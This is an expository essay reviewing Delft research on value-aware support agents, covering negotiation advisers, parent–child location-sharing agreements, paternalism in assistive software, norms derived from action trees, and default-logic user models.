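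Four of the participants then spent an hour and a half on possible improvements. They suggested that users first describe an experience in their own words and translate it into work values later. They also wanted more guidance from the program, but worried that too much would impose the system's values on them. One sketched a pie chart in which a value's slice grows as soon as the user adds that value to an entry. *Towards value focused decision support systems* (2012) acknowledges that such a small group may have produced a limited set of ideas.

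Pommeranz therefore showed ten pairs of sketches online to a larger group of 82 people, about three-quarters of them with university degrees. Each pair presented opposite versions of a feature, and respondents chose between them. Almost 80 per cent wanted to add their own values to the list, and about as many preferred personal questions to general ones. Over 70 per cent wanted to see the balance between their values change as they made an entry. About two-thirds preferred a conversation about whether a value suited them over a simple definition of it. Respondents overall had no clear preference on whether the program should point out contradictions. Older respondents tended to want it to respect their view of themselves, while younger ones were more interested in learning something new.

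More than half of the respondents (56 per cent) thought that such a tool would help many people make better decisions, but only 40 per cent said they would use it themselves. About a third expected it to tell them what they already knew. None of them had tried it. *Designing for self-reflection on values for improved life decision*, the journal version of this research, says only that a stronger focus on values could lead to better decisions. The studies didn't follow anyone into a job negotiation to test this.

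### On the train and in front of the boss

Pommeranz had begun her research with a more basic question, whether people would use a negotiation adviser at all. Earlier systems had mostly served for training and research. In a study she cites, 80 per cent of users expected to prepare with such a system, but only 61 per cent expected to use it while negotiating. She suspected that designers had neglected the social side of negotiation. With colleagues, she made short films of five situations in which people use an imaginary version of the Pocket Negotiator:

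- On the train to a job interview, Martin looks up typical salaries and practises with a virtual interviewer.
- At home, a couple enter their separate wishes for a house, and the device suggests that they calm down when it detects angry voices.
- Mary negotiates with an estate agent by phone, with the adviser open on her laptop.
- At a car dealer's, a couple tell the salesman about the device and consult it in front of him.
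- Bianca renegotiates her contract with her boss and pretends to be using the device only for notes.

Twelve experts, including negotiation trainers, lawyers, personnel staff and trade union representatives, discussed the films first. Most opposed using the device face to face, because they thought a job applicant could hardly watch the employer and make a good impression while reading advice. They saw more use for it in preparation and training, which is one reason Pommeranz turned to studying how people work out their preferences. They also questioned the film about the couple. They thought a program that shows a couple where their wishes clash might start an argument, and that the two should talk about their underlying values instead.

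Twenty school pupils aged 16 to 18 were quite critical, although the experts had expected young people to be more tolerant because they had grown up with mobile phones. Some found Bianca's behaviour strange and unsocial, and others thought it acceptable as long as her boss didn't notice. They also thought the device would be fine if everyone had one.

In the online survey, 120 people from 18 countries watched the films or read illustrated versions of them. Bianca's use of the device averaged 3.06 for social acceptability on a scale from 1 to 7. It was the only situation with an average below the midpoint of 4. The phone call and the train journey scored highest, while the car dealer's and the couple's home were closer to neutral.

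Pommeranz concludes that people accept the device most readily when the other party is unaware of it, as on the phone, but respondents accepted it least in Bianca's case, where her boss was also unaware of it. Their comments suggest why, as some objected that she was lying, and one wrote that "stealth mode would make me extremely nervous". Others thought it rude to look at a screen while talking to one's boss, or feared looking unable to think for themselves. On the phone, Mary could keep quiet about the device without inventing a story, and she could read its advice without the agent seeing.

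Respondents minded the device less in the car film, where the salesman knew about it. Several doubted that he would approve, but others reasoned that he would have to accept it or lose the sale. The couple could also buy from someone else, whereas Bianca had to go on working with her boss. The films differed in all these ways, so the survey can't show what difference the other party's knowledge made. Testing that would have required at least one more film, in which Bianca tells her boss about the device.

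In all five situations, the best predictor of whether respondents intended to use the device was whether they believed people important to them would want them to. At the car dealer's, no other factor that Pommeranz tested improved the prediction. In Bianca's case, social acceptability was the second-best predictor. These predictors may look stronger than they are, because respondents answered all the questions in one sitting and may have tried to be consistent. Respondents also wrote that they ask friends for advice before an important negotiation, so Pommeranz proposed connecting users with their friends, who could comment on each other's decisions.

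Pommeranz had also expected the device to appeal most to people who dislike negotiating, but found no such connection in the survey. This is a poor sign for a program intended for inexperienced negotiators. The respondents were mostly inexperienced, since only about a quarter negotiated regularly at work. They were also highly educated and came from personal networks and online forums, so the averages are weak evidence about the general public.

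The survey's main limitation is that respondents were judging a device that didn't exist. They couldn't tell whether it was easy to use, so Pommeranz left that question out. They could judge its usefulness only from films in which everything worked and most of the negotiations ended well. A real adviser might be slower and less helpful than Martin's, or so useful that people would put up with some embarrassment. The survey is better evidence about the situations, because people know what it is like to sit opposite a boss. Even so, with a better salary at stake, they might not react the way they said they would.

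Other researchers have tested acceptance with a working system. *An Empirical Investigation of the Acceptance of Electronic Negotiation Support Systems* reports a laboratory experiment with Negoisst, a program that also supports the messages between negotiators, and concludes that this support strongly affects how useful people find the program. *User Acceptance of Web-Based Negotiation Support Systems* points out that negotiation over the web requires all parties to take part, so it also considers whether users expect their partner to negotiate online. The Pocket Negotiator advises only one side, so it doesn't need the other party's agreement. Still, many students in the bidding experiment never asked for a suggestion, even though their employer was only a program and could not be offended.

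## Support that other people have a say in, and the charge of paternalism (2013–2018)

The Pocket Negotiator serves one person, who can leave it at home if it embarrasses him, but a child whose parents have put a tracking app on her phone may not have that option. Apps such as Life360 show parents where their children are at any moment. Parents use them for safety, but constant monitoring can take away some of a child's privacy and the chance to take responsibility for herself. In his Delft doctoral thesis, *Normative Social Applications*, which van Riemsdijk co-supervised, Kayal (2017) asked whether parents and children would do better with an app that lets them agree on when to share a location.

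Kayal began with six parents and six of their children, aged six to eight, from a Dutch town of about 30,000 people. For three weeks the families took photographs, wrote notes and marked maps of their daily lives. The parents then discussed this material, while the children talked separately with a schoolteacher about technology and what their parents let them do. While drawing on the map, one parent had noticed that the exercise revealed information about their child: "You now know how my kid goes to the football field."

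Kayal inferred the families' values from such remarks, using the psychologist Milton Rokeach's list of values. When a parent asked for a safer internet for children, for example, he took this as a sign that the parent valued family security. The results depend partly on his interpretation. A second researcher checked about a fifth of the labels he had attached to the transcripts and rejected one in five of them.

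Kayal arrived at seven values: family security, freedom, independence, friendship, social recognition, inner harmony and responsibility. They belong to different people, since freedom meant the children's wish for less monitoring and inner harmony meant the parents' peace of mind. An app that supports all seven therefore partly serves the parents, even though it runs on the child's phone. Privacy is missing because he had classified it as a limitation on what families can do. He added it as a value only in his last study.

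### Agreements about sharing a location

Most location apps either relied on the child to "check in" or had her phone report its position continuously. Parents who rely on check-ins may hear nothing when they are worried, while continuous tracking gives them far more information than they need. Kayal wanted families to be able to choose something in between.

Kayal adapted the computer scientist Munindar Singh's idea of a "social commitment", in which one party owes another an action when some condition holds. In his version, a user builds a request from a menu, such as "I want Paula to share her location with me if she is at the park." The user chooses whom the request binds, whether that person must or must not do something, whether the action is sharing or receiving a location, who the other party is, and a place or time. Each agreement thus contains a norm. For example, a mother can ask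 that her son receive no messages from his friends during homework, and a boy on a school trip can ask that his mother not receive his constant check-ins.

Once Paula accepts her father's request, her agent has to pass on her location when she checks in. This duty starts when she enters the park and ends when she leaves. Either of them can cancel the agreement at any time. In earlier work by Singh, cancelling after the condition is met (here, Paula entering the park) counts as a breach. Kayal dropped this rule because his agreements can last indefinitely, and people need a way to end them. His model also allows an agent to break an agreement, for instance in an emergency, although his app could not yet determine when to do so.

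A parent can make requests only of his own children, while a child can make them of her parents and of other children. These rules favour Paula, but her father may have paid for the phone, and she may expect consequences if she declines his request. In describing the model, Kayal assumes that she is free to decline and leaves power relations within families outside his research.

Kayal tested an early version of the model on 12 rules that four children and four parents had mentioned in group discussions. It could express all but one, a parent's wish that the school report a child who doesn't arrive, because the parent had not said how long the school should wait. The final version would express fewer of the rules, because Kayal removed the option of sharing a third person's whereabouts to keep the menu simple. Without that option, it could not express another parent's rule that the school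 should call if a child is not in class five minutes after lessons start.

Kayal then recruited 416 adults online and gave each four short stories about families. In one, a father wants to know when his daughter arrives at the park, where she is going alone for the first time. The participants had to solve each problem with the menu. They found the solution Kayal had in mind about 62 per cent of the time, and rated the usefulness of their agreements at nearly 8 out of 10. Some of the other solutions were also sensible. To keep a girl's phone quiet during homework, many participants blocked messages whenever she was at home, while Kayal wanted them to block a particular hour and a half. Participants solved 53 per cent of the problems that involved a third person, compared with 70 per cent of those between two people, which suggests that even adults might struggle to write rules for a whole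 family.

### A trial with 34 children

Kayal built the app and took it to three after-school centres, where 34 children aged six to eleven tried two versions. Both had check-ins and lists of friends and family, but only one had agreements. Each session lasted about an hour, and the children switched versions a week later. They drew cards with missions, such as asking a friend to let them know whenever he was in the upstairs studio. After each session, they marked on a line how their lives would change if they had the app. Kayal converted the marks into scores from 0 to 10, where 5 meant no change.

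The 31 children who attended both sessions expected the version with agreements to help more with friendship (7.4 against 6.8) and independence (6.6 against 6.2). They also found it easier to use, although it had an extra menu. The versions did not clearly differ in how much the children expected them to reduce their parents' worry about the walk to school or help their parents know where they were. An observer recorded boredom, frustration or other negative behaviour in 72 of 169 observations of the simpler version and 9 of 167 observations of the version with agreements. However, the observer could probably tell which version a child was using, and nobody else checked the observations.

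The missions also favoured the version with agreements. More than half of them had solutions that only this version offered, so it gave the children more to do. Kayal acknowledges this and says the result holds only under such conditions. The children had also played for only an hour when they predicted the effects on their lives.

The trial is even weaker evidence about parents and children, because no parents took part. The children made agreements only with each other, so none of them had to decide whether to refuse a parent's request. They gave a low score to the statement that the app acted "like a boss" over them (2.2 with agreements and 1.5 without, a difference too small to draw conclusions from). They might have answered differently if the requests had come from their parents.

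The questionnaire didn't measure privacy. Kayal also removed four questions from its independence scale, including some of the most relevant, because the answers didn't fit well with the rest. Among them were whether parents would tell the child what to do more or less often and whether they would treat him more or less like a child. The higher score for independence therefore mostly reflects what children expected to be able to do, such as arranging to meet friends, rather than independence from parents.

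### When two agreements conflict

Suppose Paul has asked his daughter Mary to share her location with him when she is at the park. He has also asked her not to share it with him between three and five, when he has a meeting. If Mary checks in at the park at four, the app can't satisfy both agreements.

Kayal's program looks for such conflicts in advance. Two agreements conflict if they bind the same person, they share at least one person on the other side, one requires an action that the other forbids, and their conditions can hold at the same time. Conditions that name two different places can never hold at the same time, but a condition about place and one about time always might. The app in the children's trial resolved conflicts by following whichever agreement the user had accepted last. Kayal wanted to know whether an app that knew people's values could predict what they want more accurately.

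He chose five: friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. A user shows how important each one is in general by adjusting the slices of a pie chart. For each agreement, the user fills in another pie chart, which shows how much the agreement supports each value. The slices of each chart add up to 1. The program then calculates, for each value,

p = |c₂ − g| − |c₁ − g|

where g is the value's slice in the general chart, and c₁ and c₂ are its slices in the charts for the earlier and the later agreement. If p is positive, the earlier agreement is closer to the user's general priorities on that value, and Kayal's theory predicts that the user will prefer it. Statistical models then estimate from people's actual choices how much weight each of the five results should have.

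Measuring closeness this way can give odd results. Say Paul gives safety a slice of 0.4 in general. He made the park agreement almost entirely for safety, so he gives safety 0.8 in that agreement's chart. He gives it only 0.1 in the chart for the meeting agreement. These slices are 0.4 and 0.3 away from his general one, so the theory ranks the meeting agreement higher on safety, although the park agreement does far more for it. The charts also have no negative slices, so an agreement that harms Mary's privacy looks the same on privacy as one that doesn't affect it.

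To test the model, Kayal recruited another 396 adults online and asked about half of them to answer as parents and the rest as eight-year-old children. Each participant worked through eight stories, arranged in pairs meant to produce conflicting agreements. When a conflict arose, the participant used a slider to show which agreement should take priority. In about a third of the pairs, participants had not made the agreements Kayal expected, so no conflict arose. This left 1,067 conflicts to analyse.

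Most people had a clear preference. They chose the later agreement 65.5 per cent of the time, and they chose the agreement that required an action over the one that forbade it 62.9 per cent of the time. Kayal compared how well different kinds of information predicted these choices.

| Information in the model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Order of the agreements | 68.4% |
| Order and values | 75.1% |
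| Order and type of norm (requires or forbids) | 77.6% |
| Order, type of norm and values | 77.9% |

All four models also allowed for differences between participants. Adding values to the model with order alone improved it by almost seven percentage points, but once the model included the type of norm, adding values improved it by only 0.3 points, which was statistically significant. That gain hardly seems worth asking people to fill in a general pie chart and another for every agreement. Kayal does not report testing the models on choices he had not used to fit them, so they might do less well with new users.

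Values may still have mattered. In most pairs, the agreement that required sharing let someone know where a child or a friend was, while the one that forbade it spared someone an interruption. A father who prefers to know that his daughter has reached the park may be choosing safety over a quiet meeting. The type of norm would then predict his choice because of the values behind it, and this experiment can't separate the effect of the norm type from the effect of those values.

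The results also raise a doubt about the theory. Under Kayal's published formula and coding of choices, the positive coefficients for safety mean that people tended to choose the agreement further from their general priorities on that value. He may have reversed a label. But the park example suggests how the pattern could be real, since an agreement made only for safety will often lie far from the priorities of someone who also cares about other things. A statistical model can predict well from such a pattern even if the theory gives the wrong reason for it.

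Kayal kept each person's general priorities but replaced their charts for the agreements with the average of everyone's charts. Adding the personal charts back brought no significant improvement. People largely agreed on what an agreement was for, so an app might be able to ask each user only about general priorities and take the rest from other users.

The stories didn't test the conflict Kayal started with, because both agreements in each pair came from the same person. A participant only had to decide which of their own requests mattered more. Kayal says he chose this arrangement for simplicity, and that conflicts between different people's requests might also depend on who has authority over whom. Another limitation is that adults played all the children. Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues later published this research as a journal article, *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in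 Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (2018).

### The 2015 proposal for socially adaptive agents

Kayal's app was an attempt to carry out part of a larger plan. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues had argued in 2015 that software supporting someone in daily life is social by nature, because other people's norms affect what it does. Their geofence contains two norms from a parent, neither written by the child. The child should not leave a set area, and if she does, the parent should be told at once. No one else can add a rule either. For example, a relative planning a birthday surprise for the parent cannot add one to keep the child's location private for an afternoon.

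Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore proposed an agent that belongs to one owner but accepts norms from other people in the owner's life. Those with "appropriate rights" could add or change norms while the agent is running. They divided the required work into questions of interaction, reasoning and ethics.

The interaction problem is to find a language for norms that families can understand and that can express what they want. Kayal's menu was one answer, and his results show how quickly this gets harder. People also need to understand why an agent did what it did. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues cite earlier assistants for office workers, whose users could be disconcerted when an assistant behaved differently from one day to the next, even when it had learned to do its job better.

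The agent should work out whether it can follow a norm before accepting it. If its owner often leaves the phone at home or goes where there is no signal, for example, it can't promise to warn a carer. It should tell the carer this, because a carer who relies on the warning may stop checking in other ways. The agent should also detect when someone is about to break a norm, while there is still time to do something about it. It might learn some norms by watching how people behave, but van Riemsdijk and colleagues think people may have to tell it the ones that affect safety.

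The ethical questions are harder because the agent would sometimes have to break a norm to serve a more important value. In their example, the owner has had an accident, and the agent gives medical data to someone who is trying to help but has no medical certificate. It would also have to refuse some uses, such as a school using a geofence to check whether a child is skipping classes. They admit that letting people change the norms may create new opportunities for abuse, and doubt that anyone will ever solve these problems completely.

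The proposal doesn't settle who has the "appropriate rights" or who grants them, and a lot depends on this. If the owner grants them, the agent resembles an assistant he has told to take messages from certain people. If a parent, a carer or the manufacturer grants them, the owner may end up carrying a device that mainly follows other people's instructions.

### Reminders, refusals and reports

Neither Kayal nor van Riemsdijk and colleagues use the word "paternalism". Kayal comes closest with "overprotection", his label for some of the parents' remarks. Whether the charge applies to agents of this kind depends on three conditions in the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition. Roughly, paternalism means interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, in the belief that this will do them good.

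A reminder that the user asked for doesn't meet these conditions. John, who gave his agent an exercise schedule, agreed to the reminders, and they leave him free not to exercise. When he grows tired of the schedule, the reminders annoy him, but he can turn them off. If the agent kept sending them after he told it to stop, it would be acting without his consent, though the interference would still be slight.

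The case is different when an agent holds someone to a goal he now rejects. Suppose the blind traveller's assistant follows what he said about safety in January and refuses to guide him to the tram crossing this morning. A sighted man could ignore the refusal and follow the street signs, but this man depends on the directions, so the refusal may well keep him from going that way. The assistant is interfering with his choice for the sake of his safety, and whether this is paternalism depends on what he agreed to in January.

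He may only have stated a priority, in which case he never gave the assistant permission to overrule him. Or he may have told it to ignore him if he asked for the crossing when he was in a hurry, as Odysseus told his crew to keep him tied to the mast whatever he said when he heard the Sirens. In that case, he has arguably consented to being overruled this morning. But he may have practised the crossing since January and changed his mind about the danger. An assistant that receives only the instruction "take the quick way" can't easily tell impatience from a considered change of mind. Kayal's agreements avoid this problem because users can cancel them at any time, but this also means that users can't rely on them to override their own later requests.

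When an agent reports to someone else, whether this is paternalistic depends on who that person is and why they want to know. The sister's rule about messages is not paternalistic if the traveller agreed to it, but it probably is if she set it up on his phone without asking him because she thinks he takes too many risks. If she instead wants the messages because she can't sleep until she knows he is home, her motive is her own peace of mind, so the third condition isn't met. But this hardly makes the secret monitoring more acceptable, since she can no longer justify it even by his safety.

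Few people object to paternalism towards small children. John Stuart Mill, one of paternalism's best-known opponents, made an exception for children and for others who still need someone to take care of them. A parent who wants to know that a six-year-old has reached school needs little justification. This argument weakens as the child grows up, and the families in Kayal's research included children's freedom and responsibility among their values. An agreement for the walk to school may suit an eleven-year-old better than a map that shows where she is all day.

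Dementia complicates matters because a person may be able to decide about some things and not others, or in the morning but not at night. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues mention that people's abilities may change over time and give this as a reason for norms that can change with them. A geofence that makes sense at two in the morning might unjustifiably restrict a walk to the shops in daylight.

### How far earlier consent can justify the agent

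The best defence of these agents is that they help users do what the users have decided to do. The user states the goal, agrees to the support, and can look up what the agent has stored. Someone who asks for help in keeping a resolution does not usually want the helper to give up at the first sign of reluctance. An agent that takes the reason for a rule into account can also interfere less. In the geofence example, it does not disturb a parent who has come home early and is out shopping with the child.

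This is a good defence of John's reminders and of Paula's agreement, if she was free to decline it. It justifies stronger interference only if the user agreed to that interference, not just to the goal. Someone who wants to exercise more may not want an agent that cancels their dinner plans. A designer could address this by separately asking users what the agent may do when they change their minds.

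Even clear consent can lapse. Someone in the early stages of dementia may agree to a geofence and, two years later, try to leave the house every evening. By then, they may no longer be able to renew the agreement or to withdraw from it in a way that others accept. In ordinary cases, people forget what they agreed to. Kayal's model allows agreements to end after a single use or continue until someone removes them, but the online menu and the children's app both left out this choice. Agreements that expire unless both parties renew them would seem a sensible default for families.

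The agent may also be wrong about what the user wants. Kayal's best model predicted 77.9 per cent of choices correctly, so it would have gone against the user's wishes in more than one conflict in five. For Paul, such an error means an unwanted message during a meeting, but for a teenager who doesn't want her parents to know where she is, it could reveal her location, and the app can't undo that. Kayal cautions that good accuracy doesn't mean people will accept an app that resolves their conflicts automatically, and suggests comparing it with one that asks them. Asking first seems better wherever a mistake would reveal something private.

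The defence is weakest when the goal came from someone else. John's exercise schedule might be his doctor's idea, and he might have accepted it to end the conversation. The agent would still store it as his goal. A child's parents may have chosen the app, the goal and the values it should serve before she first opened it. She then consents by pressing a button to accept a request that she doesn't feel able to refuse.

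Kayal's method of resolving conflicts would not help her, because someone must first decide whose pie chart the program should use. If it used her father's, his concern for safety would count in every dispute about her privacy, and her priorities would not. If it used hers, a seven-year-old could overrule a frightened parent. Averaging the two charts would treat father and daughter as equals, which is also a view about how families should work. Better predictions can't settle this, because the disagreement is about who should decide.

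Kayal suggests that respect for authority might be one of the values behind such choices. Adding it to the girl's chart could well make the predictions more accurate, but the program would record her obedience as something she values, when perhaps she only gives in because she has to. It would be more honest to store her father's rule as his, with the reason for it and the age at which it should end.

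When an adult can decide for himself, other people should have only the rights he gives them, and he should be able to take those rights back. The traveller might let his sister ask for messages but not choose his routes. Tielman and colleagues had less need to divide authority this way in their later work on deriving norms from values, because their norms amount to a person's preferences about his own behaviour.

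## Deriving advice from values: action trees, norms and revisable rules (2016–2025)

The families in Kayal's research wrote their rules by hand. Someone who wants help with daily travel or exercise would need many rules, to cover rain, roadworks, illness and early meetings, and would have to revise them whenever their life changed. The Delft researchers therefore looked for a way for the agent to work out the rules from the person's values. To do this, the agent also needs to know the person's activities and how they fit together.

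The work began with *Representing human habits* (Pasotti, van Riemsdijk and Jonker, 2016), which describes a planned agent that would record both the habits its user has and the habits the user wants. The agent would compare them and offer support where they conflict. People who act out of habit can miss exceptions and better options, and may forget why they started. For example, a man who has always driven to work may not notice that a new cycle path would serve him better.

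### Ways and parts

A year later, Pasotti, Jonker and van Riemsdijk proposed storing a person's activities in trees, which they called Action Identification Hierarchies. The tree of the blind traveller's journey to the office was of this kind. As Tielman and colleagues explain, one relation links an action to a more concrete way of doing it, and the other links an action to its parts. A small tree for getting to work might look like this:

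- Get to work
  - Way: cycle
    - Part: unlock the bicycle (necessary)
    - Part: ride to the office (necessary)
    - Part: wear sunglasses (optional)
  - Way: take the tram
    - Part: walk to the stop (necessary)
    - Part: buy a ticket (necessary)
    - Part: read the news (optional)

The two relations call for different advice. On a given morning the man can use only one way of getting to work, but he has to do all its necessary parts and can add any optional ones. An agent that confused the relations might tell him to take both the tram and the bicycle, or to choose between unlocking the bicycle and riding it. The agent can also use the tree to find alternatives by going up a level, for example to find another way to get to work if the trams aren't running.

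*Dataset for the study on Interactively building a representation of actions* (Balata, Tielman and colleagues, 2018) contains data from a study that used these trees to represent people's actions and values. The researchers also worked with blind travellers to study how well people can supply the content of such a tree.

### How a value becomes a norm

In 2018, Tielman and colleagues assigned a number to every link between an action and a value, positive if the action promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. Circumstances can change these numbers. In their example, John has back problems, so taking his umbrella scores −1 for health and his agent encourages him to leave it at home. Rain adds 3 because he could catch a cold without the umbrella, which brings the score to 2.

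The agent adds up these numbers to get a total score for the action:

S = v₁ + v₂ + … + w₁ + w₂ + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the numbers that link the action to the user's values, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of the circumstances that apply. The agent then turns the score into a norm. For each norm it records the person, the action, the larger action it belongs to, the circumstances, and whether the norm requires, forbids or permits the action. For the parts of an action, it proceeds as follows:

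1. It requires every necessary part, whatever the user's values.
2. It calculates the score of each optional part without any special circumstances. It requires the part if the score is positive, forbids it if the score is negative and permits it if the score is zero.
3. It recalculates the score for each circumstance separately, and adds a norm only if the new score leads to different advice.
4. It does the same for combinations of two circumstances, then three, and so on. It adds a norm only if the combination changes the advice from a less specific norm.

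When two norms conflict, the agent follows the one with more circumstances. Lawyers call this principle *lex specialis*.

Tielman and colleagues apply the procedure to a driver who is getting ready to leave. He always has to find his car keys. Suppose that taking sunglasses normally has no effect on his values, but bright sun adds 2 for safety and being late subtracts 1 for punctuality. On an ordinary day he may take the sunglasses (0). In bright sun he has to take them (2), and when he is late he has to leave them behind (−1). If he is late on a sunny day, the score is 1, so the agent adds a norm that he has to take them when both conditions hold. Without it, the norms for sun and lateness would contradict each other, and neither is more specific than the other.

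*Deriving norms from actions, values, and context* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2019) extended the method to different ways of doing something. The user can choose only one way, so the agent compares their scores, requires the one with the highest score and forbids the others. If several tie for the highest score, it permits all of them and forbids the rest.

An invented example shows how circumstances can reverse the advice. A man can cycle to work or take the tram. Cycling scores 2 for health and 2 for sustainability, while the tram scores 1 for sustainability and 1 for punctuality. Snow subtracts 3 from cycling's health score. When he is late, cycling gains 2 for punctuality because it is usually quicker.

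| Circumstances | Cycling | Tram | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Cycle |
| Snow | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Take the tram |
| Late | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Cycle |
| Snow and late | 2 + 2 − 3 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Cycle |

The agent stores the advice to cycle, an exception for snow, and an exception to that exception for snowy days when he is late. It stores no norm for being late on a dry day because he would cycle anyway, and Tielman and colleagues leave out such redundant norms. They also want the agent to derive its norms without asking the user more questions, serve his values as well as possible, and end up with no conflicts it can't easily resolve.

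The last row of the table is poor advice, because cycling may be quicker than the tram on a dry road but probably not in the snow. The method adds the weight for snow to the weight for being late as though the two were independent, an assumption Tielman and colleagues acknowledge. The man could correct the result by entering "late in the snow" as a separate circumstance with a weight of −2. But then somebody has to anticipate the combination, and the procedure was supposed to work out combinations automatically.

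The formula printed in 2018 also differs slightly from the one above because it adds a circumstance's weight once for every value the action affects. Snow would then subtract 3 from cycling's sustainability score as well, although Tielman and colleagues say snow does not affect the sustainability of cycling. They describe an ordinary sum in 2019, so the repeated addition was probably a slip.

The norms also contain less information than the scores. The man in the example gets the same instruction to cycle whether cycling leads by 4 points or by 1. Tielman and colleagues point out that a driver who ignores the norm about his keys won't arrive, while one who ignores the norm about sunglasses may be only a minute late. They suggest ranking the norms by how much each action affects the user's values.

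Choosing the highest score causes a different problem when all the scores are bad. In the 2019 paper, a route to the doctor scores 2 for safety by day, but late at night it drops by 5 to −3. If the only other route scored −4, the agent would require the user to take the first one, although neither is safe. A friend might suggest taking a taxi or going in the morning. Tielman and colleagues work with two levels of the tree at a time and describe no rule for moving up a level when every option below is bad.

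The calculation leaves out how important each value is to the user. Tielman and colleagues say importance would be easy to add, for instance by multiplying each number by a weight, as the Pocket Negotiator does. They also mention other researchers' idea that a value temporarily matters less once the person has done enough for it. Someone who had already exercised three times that week could then take the tram without the agent objecting.

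Still, deriving norms has an advantage over writing them by hand. If the man moves to a house beside a tram stop, he can change one or two numbers and the agent will recalculate all the norms that depend on them. He can also write a norm himself, and the agent can check whether it conflicts with the existing ones. A conflict may mean that some of the agent's numbers are wrong. All this assumes that the numbers are available. Neither paper reports a test with users, so it is unclear whether people would recognise the derived norms as their own.

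### Good intentions and other people

Once an agent has a norm, it has to judge whether the user is keeping to it. Kließ, Stoelinga and van Riemsdijk (2019), in *From Good Intentions to Behaviour Change*, object that existing technology treats a norm as either satisfied or not. If someone resolves to do sports at least three times a week but occasionally manages only two sessions, a strict agent would count each of those weeks as a failure, though most people would probably say he is keeping his resolution.

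Kließ and colleagues propose probabilistic feature diagrams. Software engineers use feature diagrams to show which features of a product are compulsory, optional or alternatives to each other, so the diagrams look much like action trees. Adding probabilities makes it possible to record both whether and how often a person should do something.

Suppose a man would be content to keep his resolution in 80 per cent of weeks. If he does so and the weeks are independent, he has an 89 per cent chance of missing at least one week out of ten, which a strict agent would count as a failure. An agent that stored the 80 per cent could instead check whether he was falling short of it. He would miss two weeks in ten on average, and five or more only about 3 per cent of the time if he were still keeping to his norm, so a reminder would be reasonable after five misses. The disadvantage is that such an agent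 reacts slowly, because it needs several weeks of evidence to distinguish a man who has given up from one having a few bad weeks. Real weeks are also less independent than the calculation assumes, since one bout of flu can spoil two in a row.

The trees also have a gap concerning other people. Tielman and colleagues note that a tree can include sending a text without recording who receives it. The agent therefore can't derive a duty towards a particular person. Suppose a man's sister, who has just lost her job, asks him to go for a drink on Tuesday, when he usually goes to the gym. He would probably answer differently if a colleague had asked, even though the action in the tree would be the same.

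In *What Does It Take to Create Social Awareness for Support Agents?*, Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2019) argue that agents need to understand social situations, especially when their advice could affect the user's relationships. They ask what knowledge and forms of reasoning this would require. TU Delft lists several later papers on the subject by Kola and colleagues, including a feasibility study, an attempt to learn about personal values by grouping situations according to their psychological characteristics, and a method for predicting which social situations deserve priority.

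Tielman's method could use such predictions, since it can treat a social situation as a circumstance. If the agent expected the man to give his sister priority, it could lower the score of going to the gym that evening. But a wrong guess would do more harm here than with umbrellas, because the sister might be hurt if he turned her down on the agent's advice.

In *What Can I Do to Help You?*, Tielman, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff later objected that most support systems handle a single type of change without considering how it fits into the rest of a person's life. For example, a man who wants to stop driving to work may have to get up earlier, and so go to bed earlier. They also argued that people can only decide freely what to change if the system can represent what they want to change and reason about it.

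### Rules with exceptions

Tielman's method needs a number for every circumstance that could change the advice. But nobody can think of all these circumstances in advance, and the agent will often not know which ones apply. Johanna Wolff at the University of Twente and her colleagues, including de Boer and van Riemsdijk, therefore chose a logic designed for incomplete information. *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents* (2024) presented the first version of their approach.

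Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, uses rules that normally hold but allow exceptions. A default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent. If the agent can establish the prerequisite and cannot prove the justification false, it infers the consequent. In Wolff's rules, the justification and the consequent are the same. For example, in the rule "If it is Tuesday and nothing rules out a run, suggest a run", Tuesday is the prerequisite, and the run is both the justification and the consequent.

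In ordinary logic, new information never cancels a conclusion. If an agent has the rule "on Tuesdays the user runs" and learns one Tuesday that he has sprained his ankle and can't run, it has a contradiction. A programmer could add exceptions for sprained ankles, rain, flu, funerals and anything else that might prevent a run, but the agent would then have to confirm that none of them applied before giving advice. With a default rule, the agent can suggest a run without these checks, and it withdraws the suggestion if it learns of something that rules a run out.

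Default rules can conflict. If running and yoga are both possible but the user wants only one workout a day, the agent can draw two consistent sets of conclusions, which logicians call extensions. It chooses between them by ranking the rules, for example according to the user's preferences.

*Defining an Adaptable Framework for Behaviour Support Agents in Default Logic* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a second version with an agent that recommends one exercise a day. It can suggest walking or yoga (low intensity), or running or weight training (higher intensity). The user prefers yoga to walking and running to weight training. When his blood pressure is elevated, higher-intensity exercise is the goal and takes priority over low-intensity exercise.

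The agent reasons about the circumstances first, then the goal, then the action. By default it assumes that the user's blood pressure is normal, but today's reading shows otherwise, so it drops this assumption. It selects a higher-intensity workout as the goal and recommends a run, because the user prefers running to weights. Three other consistent extensions end in weights, yoga or walking, but none respects all of these priorities.

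### What a correction changes

Now suppose the user objects that he doesn't want to run because it is raining. The agent had no rule about rain. Wolff and colleagues make five changes:

1. They add rain to the current circumstances.
2. They add a default rule that it is dry unless the agent knows otherwise.
3. They delete the rule that allows a run in any circumstances.
4. They add a rule that allows a run only when it is dry.
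5. They rank the new rule above the one for weight training, as before.

The agent can no longer infer that running is suitable, so it recommends weight training. Wolff and colleagues also consider two men who reject a run for other reasons. One man's running route is closed for construction, and the other no longer sees running as an option. All three users get the same advice today but should get different advice later.

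| What the user means | What changes in the agent | Advice today | Advice when it is dry and the route is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't run in the rain | Running now requires dry weather | Weights | Run |
| His route is closed | The agent stores as a fact that he can't run | Weights | Weights, until someone deletes the fact |
| He has given up running | The agent loses its rule for running | Weights | Weights |

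A user can't tell from today's recommendation alone whether the agent has understood him. He may find out weeks later, when the agent still recommends weights on a sunny day. Even the right correction works only if the agent learns that the rain has stopped.

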